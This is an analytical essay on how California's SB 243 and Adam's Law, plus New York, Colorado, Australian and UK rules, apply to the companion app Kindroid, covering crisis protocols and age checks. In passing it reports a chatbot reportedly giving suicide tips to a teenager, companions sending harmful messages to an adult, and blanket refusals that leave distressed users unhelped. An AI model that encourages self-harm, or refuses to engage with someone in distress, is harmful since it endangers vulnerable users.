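SB 243 almost certainly covers Kindroid. The text of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people use in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition also includes having human-like features and sustaining a relationship over many interactions. Kindroid's characters have names, faces and voices, and the app's memory carries the relationship from one chat to the next. On the App Store, the company calls Kindroid "the most advanced AI companion app on the market".

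The act exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants and some video game characters. Kindroid is unlikely to qualify for the video game exemption, even though its marketing now emphasizes interactive fiction and text games. That exemption covers only bots that keep to the subject of the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and Kindroid's characters can discuss all of these.

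SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The act has no exemption for small companies, so Kindroid has the same duties as a much larger rival.

### Duties towards every user

SB 243 requires an operator to give clear notice that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. Levi, McTigue and Slawe note in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and they advise companies to give the notice anyway. Someone who has just written a companion's personality is unlikely to be misled, but a friend invited into one of Kindroid's group "Rooms" might be, because they may not know which members are companions.

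Operators must also warn users, in the app and on the website, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Kindroid's adults-only notice makes a similar point, but a cautious lawyer would probably add the act's own wording.

The crisis protocol is the most demanding of these duties. Kindroid may not let its companions talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must show a notification referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

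From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, without identifying users. The first report would cover 2026, so Kindroid should already be counting. The office will publish the data, which could be the first public figures on how often Kindroid's users talk about suicide.

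Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the act defines neither term, and warns that operators may have to examine conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. An operator can't comply without at least an automated check, which bears on the dispute over whether Kindroid checks private chats.

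### An adult who mentions suicide

SB 243 does not restrict an adult's explicit roleplay with a companion they created, because the law's only clause on sexual content protects users the operator knows to be minors.

Daniel then writes that he has been thinking about killing himself. Kindroid must refer him to a crisis service, and its protocol must aim to stop the companion from producing self-harm content. This applies even if he wrote a persona that backs all his decisions, because the act has no exception for consent. The duty begins as soon as he expresses the thought, but Kindroid's own rule, as a reviewer describes it, covers only imminent self-harm. A company that waited until self-harm was imminent could break the law for weeks.

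The act does not require Kindroid to end the roleplay, call the police or tell Daniel's family. It also makes no exception for fiction, so if Daniel was speaking as a character, he may still see a helpline number in the middle of his story. This is a minor interruption if the notice is brief.

If Kindroid shows him nothing and he is injured as a result, he can sue under the act's private right of action without waiting for a public authority. He could recover his actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and could obtain a court order. He would have to show that the violation caused the injury, which may be difficult. The act does not specify whether ten missed messages count as ten violations.

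### A 16-year-old who says she is 18

Priya, 16, signed up by stating that she was 18. SB 243 gives known minors three further protections:

- The operator must tell them that they are talking to an AI.
- At least every three hours, it must remind them to take a break and that the companion is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

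Priya gets none of these as long as Kindroid believes she is an adult. She would still get the crisis referral, which the act requires for everyone.

If she then mentions her tenth-grade homework, it is unclear whether Kindroid "knows" that she is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum says the answer may depend on what information the operator collects and how the act interacts with other California laws. An operator has little incentive to look for such clues, because finding them creates duties.

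The sexual content clause also covers only visual material and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so a written sex scene between two fictional characters seems to fall outside it. Kindroid's own rules would bar Priya from the app, but only once the company learned her age.

### What the published protocols look like

It is unclear whether Kindroid has published a crisis protocol, and Meng does not seem to have commented publicly on SB 243. The rules of some of Kindroid's rivals show what compliance can involve.

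Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers Pi, the company's conversational assistant, and cites the California statute. The company last updated the protocol ten days before SB 243 took effect. When Pi detects suicidal content, it acknowledges the user's distress, encourages the user to seek support and gives local crisis resources through an outside service called Throughline.

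Chai takes a blunter approach. According to its *Urgent Help and Support Services*, the app scans every message for self-harm content as the user sends it. If it finds any, it either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer response, and it refers users who express an intent to harm themselves to crisis services. This is a change from the practice eSafety criticised in 2025. Users and regulators can test the app against this published protocol, though publishing it doesn't prove that the system works.

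JanitorAI, whose users write and share characters, lets characters struggle with suicidal thoughts in a serious story but bans content that encourages suicide, glamorises it or describes methods. These rules allow more room for fiction than Chai's scanning appears to, but they would not satisfy SB 243 without a crisis referral for the user.

Pi's approach seems better than Chai's refusals for someone in distress. Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. The share is small and self-reported, but a companion that stops replying could not have helped those people.

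SB 243 may lead cautious operators to make their companions refuse to discuss suicide. Its main clause is about preventing suicide "content", which could be read as content that encourages suicide. But another clause requires operators to report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", which, taken literally, includes kind and sensible responses. The act should have been clearer, but the sounder reading is that a companion may continue the conversation as long as it doesn't encourage self-harm and the user sees the referral.

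### Adam's Law and the end of self-declaration

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, first tried to amend it with SB 300. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* describes a ban on giving minors "material of sexually explicit conduct", where SB 243 says "visual material", so the change might have covered Priya's written scenes. The Senate passed the bill 38–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 300 (Padilla)*, 2026), but it went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026).

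The next day the legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, Raine had received tips from ChatGPT.

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's crisis protocol but repeals the three duties towards known minors. Operators must instead either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The second option would change Kindroid drastically. By default, companions could not draw on earlier conversations or send push notifications. Sessions would be limited to one hour, and total use to two hours a day. The company would also have to take reasonable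 measures to stop companions from simulating romantic interest, flattering users excessively or encouraging them to rely on the companion for emotional support.

Kindroid will therefore have to determine users' ages if it wants to keep its current product in California. If it also excludes minors, it avoids most of the new law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that such an operator has only two duties, checking ages and publishing a description of how it does so. The requirements for risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits apply to operators that admit children.

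The age checks will depend on how someone reaches the app. On a phone, the operating system will collect the user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to the app. If Priya's phone reports that she is 16 or 17, the law treats Kindroid as knowing this. The signal is only as reliable as the age entered on the phone, but she could no longer get in just by telling Kindroid that she is 18.

If she uses the website, there may be no signal, so Kindroid would have to reasonably determine that she is not a minor. California's attorney general proposed rules on how to do this in May 2026 and was due to finalise them by the end of the year. The draft allows face-based age estimates, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Self-declaration and age limits in the terms of service would not count. The website,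 where Kindroid's subscriptions cost less, may therefore soon have a more intrusive age check than the app.

The age-check section has no delayed start date, so it appears to apply from 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a description begins on 1 July. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but only over the detailed protections for children, most of which do not bind an operator that excludes children. A court might still decide that a company that never checked ages in effect admitted them.

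No lawsuit or enforcement action against Kindroid under SB 243 seems to have become public by early December 2026.

### New York and Colorado

New York's companion law, S-3008C, has stricter disclosure rules than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it requires a notice that the companion is an AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Adults must get these notices too, even if nobody could be misled. For the App Store reviewer who talked to Pepper for nearly three hours, the law would have required only the opening notice.

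The New York law refers to a companion's ability to remember users and to start conversations unprompted. Kindroid does both, though California's definition mentions neither. New York also requires reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm, so a protocol that satisfies California's law should meet much of that requirement.

Colorado passed a law in 2026 that requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Eichen and Leong read the state's draft rules as accepting largely the same techniques as California's. If they are right, Kindroid could use the same age-estimation system in both states.

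### Australia and the UK

Since 9 March 2026, Australian codes have required AI services to keep pornography, extreme violence, and self-harm and eating disorder material away from under-18s, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) summarises the regulator's statement as requiring proof of age, but Reuters reports that a service can also comply by filtering restricted content for everyone or by blocking Australians.

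A week before the deadline, Reuters published a review of the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age assurance, and 11 had blanket filters or planned to leave. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots neither had nor planned filters or age assurance. Like Kindroid, Candy AI, Pi and Nomi promised to comply without explaining how.

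It is unclear what Kindroid then did. A blanket filter would contradict its promise of unfiltered text, so age checks or withdrawal would fit the product better. Kindroid may also have missed the deadline, as JanitorAI did when it scheduled its own checks to start on 24 April. The regulator told Reuters that it could act against app stores and search engines that give access to services breaking the rules. This may be a more realistic threat to a small American company than a fine, which Australia would have to collect from abroad.

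In the UK, JanitorAI scheduled age checks for 15 June 2026 and said the Online Safety Act 2023 required them. How the Act applies to Kindroid is less certain, because most activity on Kindroid is private, while JanitorAI is built around characters that users share.

### The case for and against these laws

Supporters of the California laws mainly cite harm to children. In *A Victory for Children*, published by his office, Senator Steve Padilla says California is filling a gap left by Washington and trying to prevent a repeat of "the social media disaster". Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, say companies released powerful companion chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections".

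This is a good argument for checking ages, but a weaker one for SB 243's crisis protocol, which also applies to adults. The messages Al Nowatzki received from his Nomi companions justify the protocol better, because an adult who really was suicidal could have received them too, and a helpline notice is a modest response to that risk.

Industry groups object mainly to the rules' cost and detail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* reports that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce considered an earlier version of Adam's Law too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that it overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final law removes part of the overlap by repealing SB 243's duties towards minors. It also exempts companies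 with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032.

The complaint about startups is fair in principle, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers. But it applies less to Kindroid, which can avoid most of the requirements of Adam's Law by keeping children out, as it says it already does. Its main new cost would be checking ages on the web, a service that outside suppliers already sell.

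OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. But *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get state chatbot laws to exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, the rules could apply mainly to dedicated companion apps, even though Adam's Law is named after someone whose death involved a general-purpose chatbot.

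The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto a different bill he signed the same day, which restricts "addictive" social media features for under-16s. The group said that bill would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Newsom had a similar worry about chatbots in 2025, when he vetoed AB 1064. That bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour, and Newsom warned that it could amount to a total ban. Kindroid's own age limit already excludes teenagers, so the new law would mostly make the company enforce that limit.
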